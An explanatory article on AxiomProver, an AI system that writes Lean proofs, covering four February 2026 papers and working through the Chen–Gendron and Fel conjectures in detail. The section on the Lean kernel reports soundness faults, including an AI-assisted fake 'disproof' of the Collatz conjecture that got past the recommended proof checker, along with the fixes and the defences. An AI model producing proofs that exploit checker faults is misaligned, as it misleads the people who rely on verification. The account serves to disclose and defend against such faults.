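# AxiomProver and the four mathematical problems of February 2026

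## What did Axiom announce in February 2026, and what is a machine-checked proof?

AxiomProver is an artificial intelligence system for mathematical research that Axiom Math, a startup in Palo Alto, California, is developing. It takes a problem in ordinary mathematical language and tries to return a formal proof, written in the programming language Lean and strict enough for a computer to check every step. In the first days of February 2026, Axiom posted four papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians share work before journal review, and credited the central proof in each to AxiomProver.

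Three of the papers are dated 3 February, and the fourth, on the Chen–Gendron conjecture, is dated 4 February. On 5 February the company published a blog post about Fel's conjecture, Axiom Math's *Proof of Concept* (2026). Two days later, in *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, Nguyễn (2026) asked on the Lean users' chat forum whether the new result was a big deal, and another user pointed out that four papers now mentioned the system. In all four, the authors present the work as a test case for a tool they are still building.

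### The four results

Two of the papers prove published conjectures. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one*, proved a claim about whether a certain count of pairs of integers is odd or even. Dawei Chen, a coauthor, had conjectured it with Quentin Gendron in 2022, and several of their results on the geometry of surfaces depended on it. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, proved a formula that Leonid Fel had conjectured in 2022. A numerical semigroup is a set of whole numbers like the amounts one can pay exactly with coins of 3 and 5 units. Fel's formula links the amounts one cannot pay (here 1, 2, 4 and 7) to the degrees of the semigroup's syzygies, which are roughly relations among relations in the algebra that goes with it.

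The third paper, *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026), answers a question that its authors posed themselves. It shows that almost every prime divides none of the numerators in an initial stretch of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for sums of powers and in much of number theory. The authors wrote that the theorem is new "to the best of our knowledge" and that its methods are standard for specialists. Axiom Math's post on the theorem, *Primes*, called it "an open problem", which is an overstatement because the paper traces the question to nobody else.

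Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Dead Ends in Square-Free Digit Walks*, worked out how rare "dead ends" are. A number is square-free if no perfect square above 1 divides it, and a square-free number is a dead end if none of the ten numbers made by appending a digit to it is square-free. The question grew out of a 2024 article by Steven J. Miller and four colleagues, whose probabilistic model predicted far too many dead ends. Leon Mirsky was later found to have obtained the February paper's result in 1947. Miller's group had also conjectured that one can keep appending digits forever and get a square-free number each time, which the February paper does not settle.

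| Result | Field | Who posed the question, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | Number theory, with a use in the geometry of surfaces | Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron, 2022 | Published conjecture, now proved |
| Fel's conjecture | Numerical semigroups, between number theory and algebra | Leonid Fel, 2022 | Published conjecture, now proved |
| Partial regularity theorem | Number theory: primes and Bernoulli numbers | The paper's own authors, 2026 | Proved; new as far as its authors know |
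| Dead-end density result | Number theory: square-free numbers | Grew out of work by Miller and colleagues, 2024 | Proved, but known since 1947 |

### Conjectures, congruences and densities

A conjecture is a precise claim that someone has proposed, usually with evidence, but that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A theorem is a claim with a proof. No number of examples turns a conjecture into a theorem. For instance, $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every integer $n$ from 0 to 39, but equals $41^2$ at $n=40$. Chen and Gendron had numerical evidence for their claim, but they still had to mark every result that depended on it as conditional.

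The notation $a \equiv b \pmod k$, read "a is congruent to b modulo k", means that $k$ divides $a-b$, or equivalently that $a$ and $b$ leave the same remainder when divided by $k$. For example, $17 \equiv 5 \pmod{12}$, which is why 17:00 is five o'clock. Congruences modulo the same number can be added and multiplied, so one can calculate with small remainders instead of large numbers. Whether 49 divides $10N+3$, for instance, depends only on the remainder of $N$ modulo 49. The proof about dead ends uses this kind of fact throughout.

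Parity, the property of being odd or even, is congruence modulo 2. In the Chen–Gendron conjecture, a congruence modulo $k$ determines which pairs of integers to count. The conclusion is a congruence modulo 2, so it would give only whether the number of pairs is odd or even.

Density makes "how common" precise for infinite collections. Count the integers up to $X$ that have some property, divide by $X$, and let $X$ grow:

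$$\text{density} = \lim_{X\to\infty}\frac{\#\{n\le X : n \text{ has the property}\}}{X}.$$

Of the first 10 positive integers, 7 are square-free, and of the first 100, 61 are. The proportion approaches $6/\pi^2$, about 0.608, as the range grows. The corresponding limit for dead ends in base 10 is about $1.317\times10^{-9}$, or roughly 13 in every ten billion integers.

For a statement about primes, the denominator is the number of primes up to $X$ instead. "Almost all" means density one, which allows infinitely many exceptions. For example, almost all positive integers are not perfect squares. There are infinitely many squares, but only 1,000 of them up to a million, and their share shrinks toward zero as the range grows. In the partial regularity theorem, "almost all" primes has this same meaning, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about any particular prime.

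### Lean and Mathlib

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. It is based on dependent type theory, as Ono and Zhang (2026) note in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields*. Ordinary programming languages have types such as "integer" and "text", and a compiler will reject a program that multiplies a word by a number. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. Each statement is a type and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, so checking a proof is the same kind of task as checking that a program does not mix up its types.

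A small example shows the parts:

```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines `odd`. `n : Nat` introduces a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), `Prop` marks `odd n` as a statement rather than a number, and the text after `:=` gives its meaning, that there exists a `k` with $n = 2k+1$. The second line gives the theorem's name, then its statement, `odd 3`, after the colon and its proof after `:=`. An example is enough to prove that something exists, so the angle brackets contain the value 1 for `k` and a proof that $3 = 2\cdot1+1$. The words `by decide` call a routine that proves this second part by calculation.

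The example follows one in the slides *Lean* by Leonardo de Moura, who created the language. If one writes 2 in place of 1, Lean rejects the line, because $2\cdot2+1$ is 5. The slides then prove that the square of any odd number is odd, a theorem that covers infinitely many cases. The proof sets $n = 2k+1$ and gives $2k^2+2k$ as the number that has to exist, and Lean confirms that $(2k+1)^2 = 2(2k^2+2k)+1$.

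Building every research proof from definitions like these would be impractical, so new proofs draw on Mathlib, the community's library of mathematics already checked in Lean. A proof can cite a Mathlib theorem much as a paper cites a textbook. If Mathlib lacks a result the proof needs, someone has to prove it in Lean first. The proof file for the partial regularity theorem has about 3,500 lines, and according to Chen and colleagues, more than 1,000 of them establish a consequence of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a classical result that their prose proof simply cites.

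This affected which problems Axiom picked. Chen and colleagues say they chose Fel's conjecture partly because they expected that it could be proved using Mathlib, without a full formal theory of semigroups and syzygies. The four problems are therefore not a random sample of open questions in mathematics.

### The kernel

Commands such as `decide` are tactics, small programs that construct proofs. Some are elaborate, anyone can write new ones, and any of them may contain mistakes. Lean therefore separates the search for a proof from the check. Tactics must produce a proof term, which spells out every step of the proof. The kernel, a program of a few thousand lines, then checks each piece of the term. For example, where the term applies a theorem of the form "A implies B", the kernel confirms that the term supplies a proof of A before it accepts B. The kernel rejects the whole proof if any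 piece fails the check.

A proof's correctness therefore does not depend on whether a person, a tactic or an AI system wrote it, and the kernel applies the same rules in each case. As de Moura puts it, "you only need to trust the small kernel". This matters a good deal for AI-written mathematics, because language models can produce arguments that read well but are wrong, and a referee may need weeks to find the error.

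But the kernel is also software, and it has had faults, two of which its maintainers repaired in July 2026. Lean (2026) announced the first repair on 22 July. The fault let a malicious program in the same process as the kernel make it accept a proof of False, a contradiction from which every other statement follows. Patrick Hulin had found the fault with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second fault was worse because it also let invalid proofs past comparator, the tool the project recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of integers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited the fault. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False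 and reported it, and the developers had a fix within the hour. Lean (2026) issued the corrected version the same day.

One defence is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different programmers, since two programs rarely share a mistake. A June 2026 presentation from Lean (2026) lists alternatives to the standard kernel, including nanoda, which is written in another programming language. The project also runs a public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, that gives each checker valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. Nanoda did not have the second July fault, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that fault and a different one in nanoda.

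Axiom's February proofs ran on Lean 4.26.0, which predates both repairs. The current package pages for two of them, *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* and *Almost all primes are partially regular*, list 4.34.0-rc2 as the version that verified the files. Because that version is later than both repairs, the July faults are a poor reason to doubt these two proofs.

### What a correct proof can leave open

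Two words in a Lean file should make a reader suspicious. The first is `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts the line `theorem three_is_even : ∃ k, 3 = 2 * k := sorry` with a warning, even though the theorem is false. A finished proof must not contain `sorry`, but the word has legitimate uses. *AIProver* (2026), which describes another system for putting research mathematics into Lean, includes instructions for a model to write only the statement of a theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof.

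The second word is `axiom`, which declares a statement true without proof. Lean comes with three standard axioms that most mathematicians accept, including the axiom of choice. But a file can add others, and one false axiom makes every statement provable. The command `#print axioms` lists all the axioms a theorem depends on and also shows any leftover `sorry`.

A harder problem is that the kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, which may not be what the mathematician meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $3-5$ is 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula copied symbol for symbol from a paper can therefore mean something different in Lean. The hypotheses may also contradict one another. For example, "every natural number smaller than 0 is equal to its own successor" has a valid proof because no such number exists.

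AxiomProver writes both the formal statement and the proof. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers supply the problem in ordinary language, the system translates it into Lean and develops a proof, a separate checker verifies every step, and human mathematicians then write an accompanying academic explanation. AxiomProver outputs the statement as `problem.lean` and the proof as `solution.lean`.

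A program can confirm that the proof file matches the statement file. Lau (2026), in an appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv*, a later Axiom paper, gives the steps for checking that the proof file proves what the statement file left open and has not changed any definitions. A person who can read both the statement file and the English must still check that they mean the same thing. This is manageable because the statement file is usually far shorter than the proof.

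Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is new. It checks a proof against rules and a library that contains only part of published mathematics. The dead-end density result is not new, because of Mirsky's 1947 paper, but this does not affect the soundness of its formal proof. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics that AI maintains, lists that proof along with the proof of Fel's conjecture.

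## How was the Chen–Gendron conjecture proved?

The Chen–Gendron conjecture is about counting pairs of whole numbers, but it comes from the geometry of surfaces made of flat pieces, such as the surface of a cube. A cube's surface is flat on each face and also across each edge, because one can unfold two neighbouring faces onto a table without stretching them. It is not flat at its eight corners, where three squares meet and the angles add up to 270 degrees instead of 360.

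### Flat surfaces and k-differentials

If you draw an arrow on one face of the cube and slide it around a corner, keeping its direction fixed as it crosses each edge, it comes back turned by 90 degrees. Any round trip on the cube turns an arrow by a multiple of 90 degrees. Apisa and Aygun (2026) explain in *Components of strata of k-differentials and their orbit closures* that, for a whole number $k$, a k-differential amounts to a flat surface with cone points (like the cube's corners) on which every round trip turns an arrow by a multiple of $360/k$ degrees. Since $360/4 = 90$, the cube carries a 4-differential.

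A k-differential is written as $f(z)\,dz^k$ on a Riemann surface, a surface with complex numbers as local coordinates. The function $f$ may have zeros, where it vanishes, and poles, where it becomes infinite. A zero of order $s$ gives a cone angle of $360(s+k)/k$ degrees. A pole counts as a zero of negative order, and at a pole of order $k$ or more the surface stretches out to infinity. The orders always add up to $k(2g-2)$, where the genus $g$ is the number of holes in the surface (0 for a sphere or a cube, 1 for a torus). On the cube, $k=4$ and each of the eight corners has $s=-1$, so the orders add up to $-8 = 4\cdot(-2)$.

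All k-differentials with the same genus and list of orders form a space called a stratum. Geometers want to know whether a stratum is connected, that is, whether one can deform any surface in it into any other while keeping the cone angles fixed throughout. Maxim Kontsevich and Anton Zorich settled this in 2003 for $k=1$ without poles, where a stratum has at most three connected components. To show that two surfaces lie in different components, one needs a quantity that no deformation can change, such as spin parity.

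### Spin parity

Take $k=1$ first, and suppose that all the orders are even. On a surface of genus $g$, choose $g$ pairs of loops $(\alpha_i,\beta_i)$ so that the loops in a pair cross once and loops from different pairs do not meet. The winding number $\mathrm{Ind}$ of a loop is the number of full turns a traveller makes while going around it. Chen and Yu (2026), in their survey *An algebro-geometric perspective on the topology of moduli spaces of differentials*, give the parity as

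$$\sum_{i=1}^{g}(\mathrm{Ind}(\alpha_i)+1)(\mathrm{Ind}(\beta_i)+1) \pmod 2,$$

a quantity also known as the Arf invariant. Pushing a loop across a zero of order $s$ changes its winding number by $s$, so the formula is reliable only if every order is even.

The same parity has an algebraic definition, which is the one that leads to integers. It uses half the order of the differential at each point. The functions on the surface whose own order, added to this half, is nowhere negative form a vector space, and the parity is whether the dimension of that space is odd or even. The dimension can jump during a deformation, but Michael Atiyah and David Mumford proved in 1971 that its parity never changes. Dennis Johnson showed in 1980 that this definition agrees with the count of turns.

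For $k>1$, the first step is to construct the canonical cover, which consists of $k$ copies of the surface, cut and glued together so that an arrow carried around a loop always returns unturned. On the cover, the $k$-differential becomes the $k$-th power of an ordinary differential. The parity of the $k$-differential is defined as the spin parity of that ordinary differential. For odd $k$, this definition applies exactly when all the orders of the original $k$-differential are even.

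For example, gluing two equilateral triangles together along all three edges makes a shape like a flat pillow. Each corner has an angle of 120 degrees, so the pillow defines a 3-differential with order $-2$ at each of its three corners. Its canonical cover has three copies of the pillow, or six triangles, which fit together into a regular hexagon. The hexagon's opposite sides are glued, making a torus with no cone points. Two straight loops on the torus cross once and have winding number 0, so the sum is $(0+1)(0+1)=1$ and the spin parity is odd.

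### From surfaces to pairs of integers

The conjecture first appeared in the appendix to *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials* by Chen and Gendron (2021, published in a journal in 2022). For even $k$, the list of orders determines the parity, and Chen and Gendron could compute it by extending Erwan Lanneau's formula for $k=2$. Odd $k$ was harder even on a sphere, because the sphere's cover can have many holes. With three singularities, the cover can have genus $(k-1)/2$.

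Chen and Gendron therefore broke the problem into smaller pieces. They showed that the parities add when two suitable surfaces are glued at a singularity and the join is smoothed. This reduces genus zero and genus one to two base cases. They solved the first, the torus with two singularities, outright. The second is the sphere with three singularities of orders $2s_1$, $2s_2$ and $2s_3$, where $s_1+s_2+s_3=-k$. If $k$ shares a factor greater than 1 with one of the $s_i$, they could either compute the parity directly or pass to a smaller $k$. This left only the case where all three $s_i$ are coprime to $k$, meaning that they share no such factor with it.

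In that case the parity is the dimension, modulo 2, of the space of functions described above, and symmetry lets us find this dimension by counting. The cover has a rotation that moves each ordinary point through a cycle of $k$ points and fixes only the three points above the singularities. Chen and Gendron chose basis functions that respect this rotation. After accounting for the halved orders, each basis function has $(k-3)/2$ remaining zeros. These are too few to fill a cycle of $k$ points, so they must all lie at the three fixed points. Each basis function therefore corresponds to a triple of non-negative integers $c_1,c_2,c_3$ with sum $(k-3)/2$, and a congruence modulo $k$ determines which triples occur. The substitution $b_i=(k-1)/2-c_i$ turns these triples into the pairs in the conjecture.

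Let $k\ge3$ be odd and let $n$ be an integer. Then $N_k(n)$ counts the pairs $(b_1,b_2)$ of positive whole numbers that meet three conditions:

- neither number is greater than $(k-1)/2$,
- their sum is at least $(k+1)/2$, and
- $b_2\equiv nb_1\pmod k$.

The geometry fixes $n$ through the congruence $ns_1\equiv s_2 \pmod k$. The conjecture is that whenever $n$ and $n+1$ are both coprime to $k$,

$$N_k(n)\equiv\left\lfloor\frac{k+1}{4}\right\rfloor\pmod 2,$$

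where $\lfloor x\rfloor$, the floor of $x$, is $x$ rounded down to a whole number.

For $k=5$ and $n=1$, both numbers are at most 2, their sum is at least 3, and the congruence forces them to be equal. Only $(2,2)$ qualifies, so $N_5(1)=1$. The formula gives $\lfloor 6/4\rfloor=1$, which is also odd. For $k=7$ and $n=1$, the numbers are at most 3 and their sum is at least 4, which leaves $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$. So $N_7(1)=2$, and $\lfloor 8/4\rfloor=2$ is also even. The pillow has $k=3$ and $n=1$, and the only pair is $(1,1)$, so the count is odd, which matches the parity found from the hexagon.

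In these examples the two sides are equal, but in general only their parities agree. With $k=7$ and $n=2$, the predicted count is 2 but the actual count is 0, which is also even. There are no pairs because $b_1=1$ gives $b_2=2$ and a sum of 3, which is too small, while $b_1=2$ and $b_1=3$ give $b_2=4$ and $b_2=6$, which are too large. For $k=19$, the predicted count is 5, and Chen and Gendron found counts of 1, 3 and 5 for different values of $n$. They checked every case up to $k=21$, and the case $n=1$ for all $k$.

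The condition on $n+1$ is necessary. For example, when $k=5$ and $n=4$, $n+1$ is divisible by 5. Taking $b_1=1$ gives 4 and $b_1=2$ gives 3. Both are above the limit of 2, so the count is 0 and the conjectured parity is wrong.

### The Jacobi symbol

The proof by Chen and colleagues starts from the right-hand side. For $k = 1, 3, 5$ and $7$, $\lfloor(k+1)/4\rfloor$ is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and adding 8 to $k$ adds 2 to the result. The result is therefore even when $k$ leaves remainder 1 or 7 modulo 8, and odd when it leaves 3 or 5. The same pattern, familiar to number theorists, determines whether 2 is a square modulo an odd prime.

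For an odd prime $p$ and an integer $a$ not divisible by $p$, the Legendre symbol $\left(\frac ap\right)$ is $+1$ if $a$ is congruent to a square modulo $p$ and $-1$ if it is not. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so $\left(\frac27\right)=1$ and $\left(\frac37\right)=-1$. The Jacobi symbol extends this to any odd positive $k$ coprime to $a$. One factors $k$ into primes, repeating a prime as often as it occurs, and multiplies the Legendre symbols:

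$$\left(\frac ak\right)=\left(\frac a{p_1}\right)\left(\frac a{p_2}\right)\cdots\left(\frac a{p_r}\right)\qquad\text{for } k=p_1p_2\cdots p_r.$$

For example, $\left(\frac2{15}\right)=\left(\frac23\right)\left(\frac25\right)=(-1)(-1)=1$. Since 2 is not a square modulo 15, the value $+1$ no longer guarantees a square when $k$ is composite. But the symbol still depends only on $a$ modulo $k$, and a standard law gives

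$$\left(\frac2k\right)=(-1)^{(k^2-1)/8},$$

which is $+1$ for $k\equiv1,7$ and $-1$ for $k\equiv3,5$ modulo 8. The conjecture is therefore equivalent to $(-1)^{N_k(n)}=\left(\frac2k\right)$.

Two classical lemmas turn Jacobi symbols into counts. Write $m=(k-1)/2$, and let $a$ be positive and coprime to $k$. Eisenstein's lemma applies when $a$ is odd:

$$\left(\frac ak\right)=(-1)^{S_k(a)},\qquad S_k(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\lfloor\frac{ai}{k}\right\rfloor.$$

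The Gauss–Schering lemma also holds for even $a$. If $G_k(a)$ is the number of remainders greater than $m$ when $a,2a,\dots,ma$ are divided by $k$, then $\left(\frac ak\right)=(-1)^{G_k(a)}$.

With $k=7$ and $a=3$, the multiples are 3, 6 and 9. Rounding $3/7$, $6/7$ and $9/7$ down gives 0, 0 and 1, so $S_7(3)=1$. The remainders are 3, 6 and 2, and only 6 exceeds 3, so $G_7(3)=1$. Both lemmas correctly give $-1$.

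### A sum of rounded fractions

To connect these lemmas with the pairs, the proof uses the sum

$$F_k(a)=\left\lfloor\frac{a+m}{k}\right\rfloor+\left\lfloor\frac{2a+m}{k}\right\rfloor+\cdots+\left\lfloor\frac{ma+m}{k}\right\rfloor.$$

Adding $m$, which is just under half of $k$, before rounding down has the same effect as rounding $ai/k$ to the nearest whole number. There are no ties because $k$ is odd. Eisenstein's sum always rounds down, so the two sums differ by 1 each time the nearest whole number lies above $ai/k$. This happens exactly when the remainder of $ai$ is greater than $m$, which is what the Gauss–Schering lemma counts. Hence

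$$F_k(a)=S_k(a)+G_k(a).$$

If $a$ is odd, both lemmas apply to the same Jacobi symbol, so $S_k(a)$ and $G_k(a)$ have the same parity and their sum $F_k(a)$ is even.

If $a$ is even, Eisenstein's lemma does not apply to $a$, but it does apply to $a+k$, which is odd and has the same Jacobi symbol. Replacing $a$ by $a+k$ adds exactly $i$ to the $i$-th term of the sum, since $(a+k)i/k=ai/k+i$. The lemmas then give

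$$S_k(a)+(1+2+\cdots+m)\equiv G_k(a)\pmod2.$$

So $F_k(a)$ has the same parity as $1+2+\cdots+m=m(m+1)/2=(k^2-1)/8$. By the law for $\left(\frac2k\right)$, this number is even for $k\equiv1,7$ and odd for $k\equiv3,5$ modulo 8, which matches the parity of $\lfloor(k+1)/4\rfloor$.

### Counting the pairs

The remaining step, and the only one that AxiomProver also proved in Lean, is the identity

$$N_k(n)=F_k(n+1)-F_k(n).$$

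One can assume $n$ is positive, since $N_k(n)$ depends only on $n$ modulo $k$. Fix a number $b$ between 1 and $m$, and let $r$ be the remainder when $nb$ is divided by $k$. Since $b$ is less than $k/2$, the rounded value of $nb/k$ either stays the same or goes up by 1 when $n$ is replaced by $n+1$. It goes up exactly when $k/2$ lies between $r$ and $r+b$, that is, when $r\le m$ and $r+b\ge m+1$.

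These are also the conditions for a pair. If $b_1=b$, the congruence forces $b_2$ to have remainder $r$, so the only candidate is $b_2=r$. It is small enough if $r\le m$, and the sum is large enough if $b+r\ge m+1=(k+1)/2$. Each value of $b$ thus contributes the same amount, 0 or 1, to both sides of the identity. For $k=7$ and $n=3$ the calculation looks like this:

| $b$ | $3b/7$ to the nearest whole number | $4b/7$ to the nearest whole number | Increase | Pair |
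|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None, since 6 is above 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | (3, 2) |
| Total | $F_7(3)=2$ | $F_7(4)=4$ | 2 | $N_7(3)=2$ |

The conjecture now follows. One of $n$ and $n+1$ is odd and the other is even, and both are coprime to $k$. The value of $F_k$ at the odd number is even, so it does not affect the parity of the difference. The value at the even number has the same parity as $\lfloor(k+1)/4\rfloor$, and therefore so does $N_k(n)$.

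The argument also explains the failure for $k=5$ and $n=4$. The identity still holds there, since $F_5(5)-F_5(4)=3-3=0$. But 5 is not coprime to $k=5$, so the lemmas about Jacobi symbols do not apply, and $F_5(5)$ is odd even though 5 is odd.

### The step that had been missed

Chen and colleagues credit AxiomProver with the observation that Jacobi symbols control the parity and the reduction to $F_k$. They call this the "key elusive step". The rest of the proof takes little work, because the lemmas are textbook facts from the nineteenth century and the new identity needs only division with remainder. The step is hard to see from the definition of $N_k(n)$, which counts pairs in a triangular region and contains no squares and no product of primes. The classical lemmas apply only after one writes the count as a difference of two sums.

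In hindsight, the 2021 paper contained a clue. To state their formula for general $k$, Chen and Gendron had sorted the prime factors of $k$ into those congruent to $\pm1$ and those congruent to $\pm3$ modulo 8. These are the primes with $\left(\frac2p\right)=1$ and $\left(\frac2p\right)=-1$, although Chen and Gendron did not describe them that way. Chen had also discussed the conjecture with the mathematician Dubi Kelmer, who is thanked in the paper.

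Geometry offered another short route. Braden and Disney-Hogg (2024), in *Orbits of Theta Characteristics*, studied surfaces with a rotation of odd order $k$ whose quotient is a sphere. Such a surface has exactly one way of halving the orders of a differential that the rotation leaves unchanged, up to a natural equivalence. Using a 1990 formula of Jean-Pierre Serre, they computed its parity. If the rotation fixes three points and moves all others in cycles of $k$, the result is

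$$3\cdot\frac{k^2-1}{8}\pmod2.$$

The canonical covers behind the conjecture are surfaces of this kind, and the rotation does not change the halving that Chen and Gendron used. They calculated that this halving has the same parity as $N_k(n)$. Since 3 is odd, $N_k(n)$ has the same parity as $(k^2-1)/8$, which is the conjecture. Nobody seems to have combined the two results in print, but a specialist who knew Serre's formula could probably have proved the conjecture in 2021. The proof through Jacobi symbols is different and more elementary, because it needs no surfaces.

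### What the proof settled in geometry

The main theorems of the 2021 paper, including one showing that spin parity separates components of strata for odd $k$, did not depend on the conjecture. Only the explicit formulas in the appendix did, and they already held for $k$ up to 21. Now that the conjecture is proved, they hold for every odd $k$.

On a sphere, let the orders be $2s_1,\dots,2s_r$ and let $d_i$ be the greatest common divisor of $k$ and $s_i$. The spin parity is the parity of the number of singularities for which

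$$\left(\frac2{d_i}\right)\ne\left(\frac2k\right).$$

Chen and colleagues give this version, which is shorter than the original. Equivalently, one counts the singularities for which $k/d_i$ leaves remainder 3 or 5 modulo 8. For example, gluing two copies of a triangle with angles of 108, 60 and 12 degrees into a pillow gives a 15-differential with orders $-6$, $-10$ and $-14$. The $s_i$ are then $-3$, $-5$ and $-7$, and the values of $k/d_i$ are 5, 3 and 15. Only 5 and 3 meet the condition, so the count is two and the parity is even.

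On a torus, the spin parity is the count from the sphere formula plus $d+1$, modulo 2, where $d$ is the rotation number. To define $d$, take two loops that cross once and measure their winding numbers in units of $1/k$ of a turn. Then $d$ is the greatest common divisor of these two numbers and all the orders. The term $d+1$ is the Arf invariant of the torus itself, and the count comes from passing to the cover.

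These formulas are useful because one can build surfaces of higher genus from spheres and tori, and the parities of the pieces add. They do not reveal any new components, since a stratum on a sphere is always connected and rotation numbers already distinguish the components on a torus.

The classification of components for $k\ge3$ in genus two and above was still open when the February paper appeared. Chen and Yu had listed it as an open problem in January 2026. Apisa and Aygun posted a complete classification in April, although a version of a paper by Chen and colleagues dated 7 July still described the classification as "largely unknown". Apisa and Aygun's result sets aside powers of lower-order differentials and the hyperelliptic components, whose surfaces all have a particular half-turn symmetry. For $k>3$, the rest of a stratum is connected unless $k$ is odd and all the orders are even.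 In that case it has exactly two components, and the Arf invariant of the surface itself distinguishes them.

In 2021, Chen and Gendron asked whether hyperelliptic symmetry and parity were enough to classify the connected components of strata of $k$-differentials. They are enough for $k>3$ and genus at least two, once powers of lower-order differentials have been split off, but not for $k=3$. Apisa and Aygun found that three strata in genus three, with orders (12), (8, 4) and (4, 4, 4), have an additional, previously unknown component.

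Much less is known about the shape of each component, such as which closed loops of deformations can be shrunk to a point. Chen and Yu expect that existing methods can answer this for k-differentials with sufficiently many simple zeros, but no general answer is known. For $k=1$ and $k=2$, mathematicians can stretch a surface in one direction to produce another surface in the same stratum, because stretching preserves gluings by translations and half-turns. This tool is missing for $k\ge3$ because stretching distorts other rotations, such as a turn of 120 degrees, and the result is in general no longer a k-differential.

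## How was Fel's conjecture proved?

Fel's conjecture comes from the coin problem, the problem of finding which amounts one can pay exactly with coins of given values. Coins of 3 and 5 units, for example, cannot make 1, 2, 4 or 7. Some amounts can be paid in more than one way, because five 3s can be exchanged for three 5s. The conjecture is an exact formula that relates the impossible amounts to such exchanges.

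### Gaps and syzygies

A numerical semigroup $S$ is a set of non-negative whole numbers that contains 0, contains the sum of any two of its members and leaves out only finitely many numbers, called its gaps. The coin values $d_1,\dots,d_m$ are its generators, and $\langle 3,5\rangle$ means the semigroup with generators 3 and 5. The generators must have no common factor above 1, because coins of 4 and 6, for example, could never make an odd amount.

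The Hilbert series of $S$ lists its members as the exponents of a power series:

$$H(z)=\sum_{s\in S}z^s,\qquad\text{which for }\langle3,5\rangle\text{ begins }1+z^3+z^5+z^6+z^8+\cdots.$$

One can try to build this series from the generators, starting with

$$\frac{1}{(1-z^3)(1-z^5)}=(1+z^3+z^6+\cdots)(1+z^5+z^{10}+\cdots).$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives one term for every combination of coins. The term $z^8$ appears once, for $3+5$, but $z^{15}$ appears twice, for five 3s and for three 5s. To list each amount only once, keep the combinations with fewer than five 3s, since one can always exchange five 3s for three 5s. The other combinations add up to $z^{15}$ times the whole product, so

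$$H(z)=\frac{1-z^{15}}{(1-z^3)(1-z^5)}.$$

For every numerical semigroup, $H(z)$ equals some polynomial $Q(z)$ divided by $(1-z^{d_1})\cdots(1-z^{d_m})$. This polynomial is the Hilbert numerator.

Algebraists replace the coins with variables. If $x$ stands for $u^3$ and $y$ for $u^5$, the exchange becomes the relation $x^5=y^3$, because both sides are $u^{15}$. This relation has degree 15, the exponent in the numerator.

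The semigroup $\langle4,5,6\rangle$ has two basic exchanges, $5+5=4+6$ with degree 10 and $4+4+4=6+6$ with degree 12. Subtracting $z^{10}$ and $z^{12}$ removes some duplicates twice. Adding $z^{22}$ corrects this and gives the numerator $1-z^{10}-z^{12}+z^{22}$. The $z^{22}$ term reflects a relation between the two exchanges, which is that multiplying them in either order gives the same result.

Fel counts the basic relations as the first layer of syzygies, the relations among them as the second layer, and so on. Degrees from odd layers enter $Q$ with a minus sign and degrees from even layers with a plus sign. *On free resolutions of some semigroup rings* (2012) recalls that a semigroup that needs all $m$ of its generators has $m-1$ layers. So $\langle3,5\rangle$ has one layer, with the single degree 15. The number of terms grows quickly, and for $\langle5,6,8,9\rangle$ the numerator has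 17 terms besides the 1, counting repeated terms separately.

### The formula

Fel studied sums of powers of these degrees in *Genera of numerical semigroups and polynomial identities for degrees of syzygies* (2020, published in a conference volume in 2022). The sum $C_r$ is found by adding the $r$th powers of the degrees in the first layer, subtracting those in the second, adding those in the third, and so on. For $\langle3,5\rangle$ it is $15^r$, and for $\langle4,5,6\rangle$ it is $10^r+12^r-22^r$.

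Fel had shown in 2017 that the first few of these sums depend only on the generators. Let $D=d_1d_2\cdots d_m$. Then $C_0=1$, the sums $C_1,\dots,C_{m-2}$ are all 0, and $C_{m-1}=(-1)^m(m-1)!\,D$. For $\langle4,5,6\rangle$, where $D=120$, this gives $10+12-22=0$ and $100+144-484=-240$. From $C_m$ onwards the gaps matter too. Fel removed the predictable factors from these later sums and studied the coefficients

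$$K_p=\frac{(-1)^m\,p!}{(m+p)!\,D}\,C_{m+p},\qquad p=0,1,2,\dots$$

For $\langle3,5\rangle$ this becomes $K_p=15^{p+1}/\big((p+1)(p+2)\big)$, so $K_0=15/2=7.5$ and $K_1=225/6=37.5$.

The conjecture expresses $K_p$ through three kinds of power sums:

- $G_r$ is the sum of the $r$-th powers of the gaps. For $\langle3,5\rangle$, $G_0=4$ is the number of gaps and $G_1=1+2+4+7=14$.
- $\sigma_k$ is the sum of the $k$-th powers of the generators, so $\sigma_1=8$ and $\sigma_2=9+25=34$.
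- $\delta_k=(\sigma_k-1)/2^k$, so $\delta_1=3.5$ and $\delta_2=8.25$.

It also needs a sequence of polynomials $T_n$. Fel had found them by looking at alternating sums such as $x^n+y^n-(x+y)^n$. For $n=3$ this equals $-3xy(x+y)$, and removing the factor $-6xy$ leaves $(x+y)/2$, which is $T_1$ for two numbers. The same procedure works for any number of variables, and the results look the same each time if one writes them in terms of power sums:

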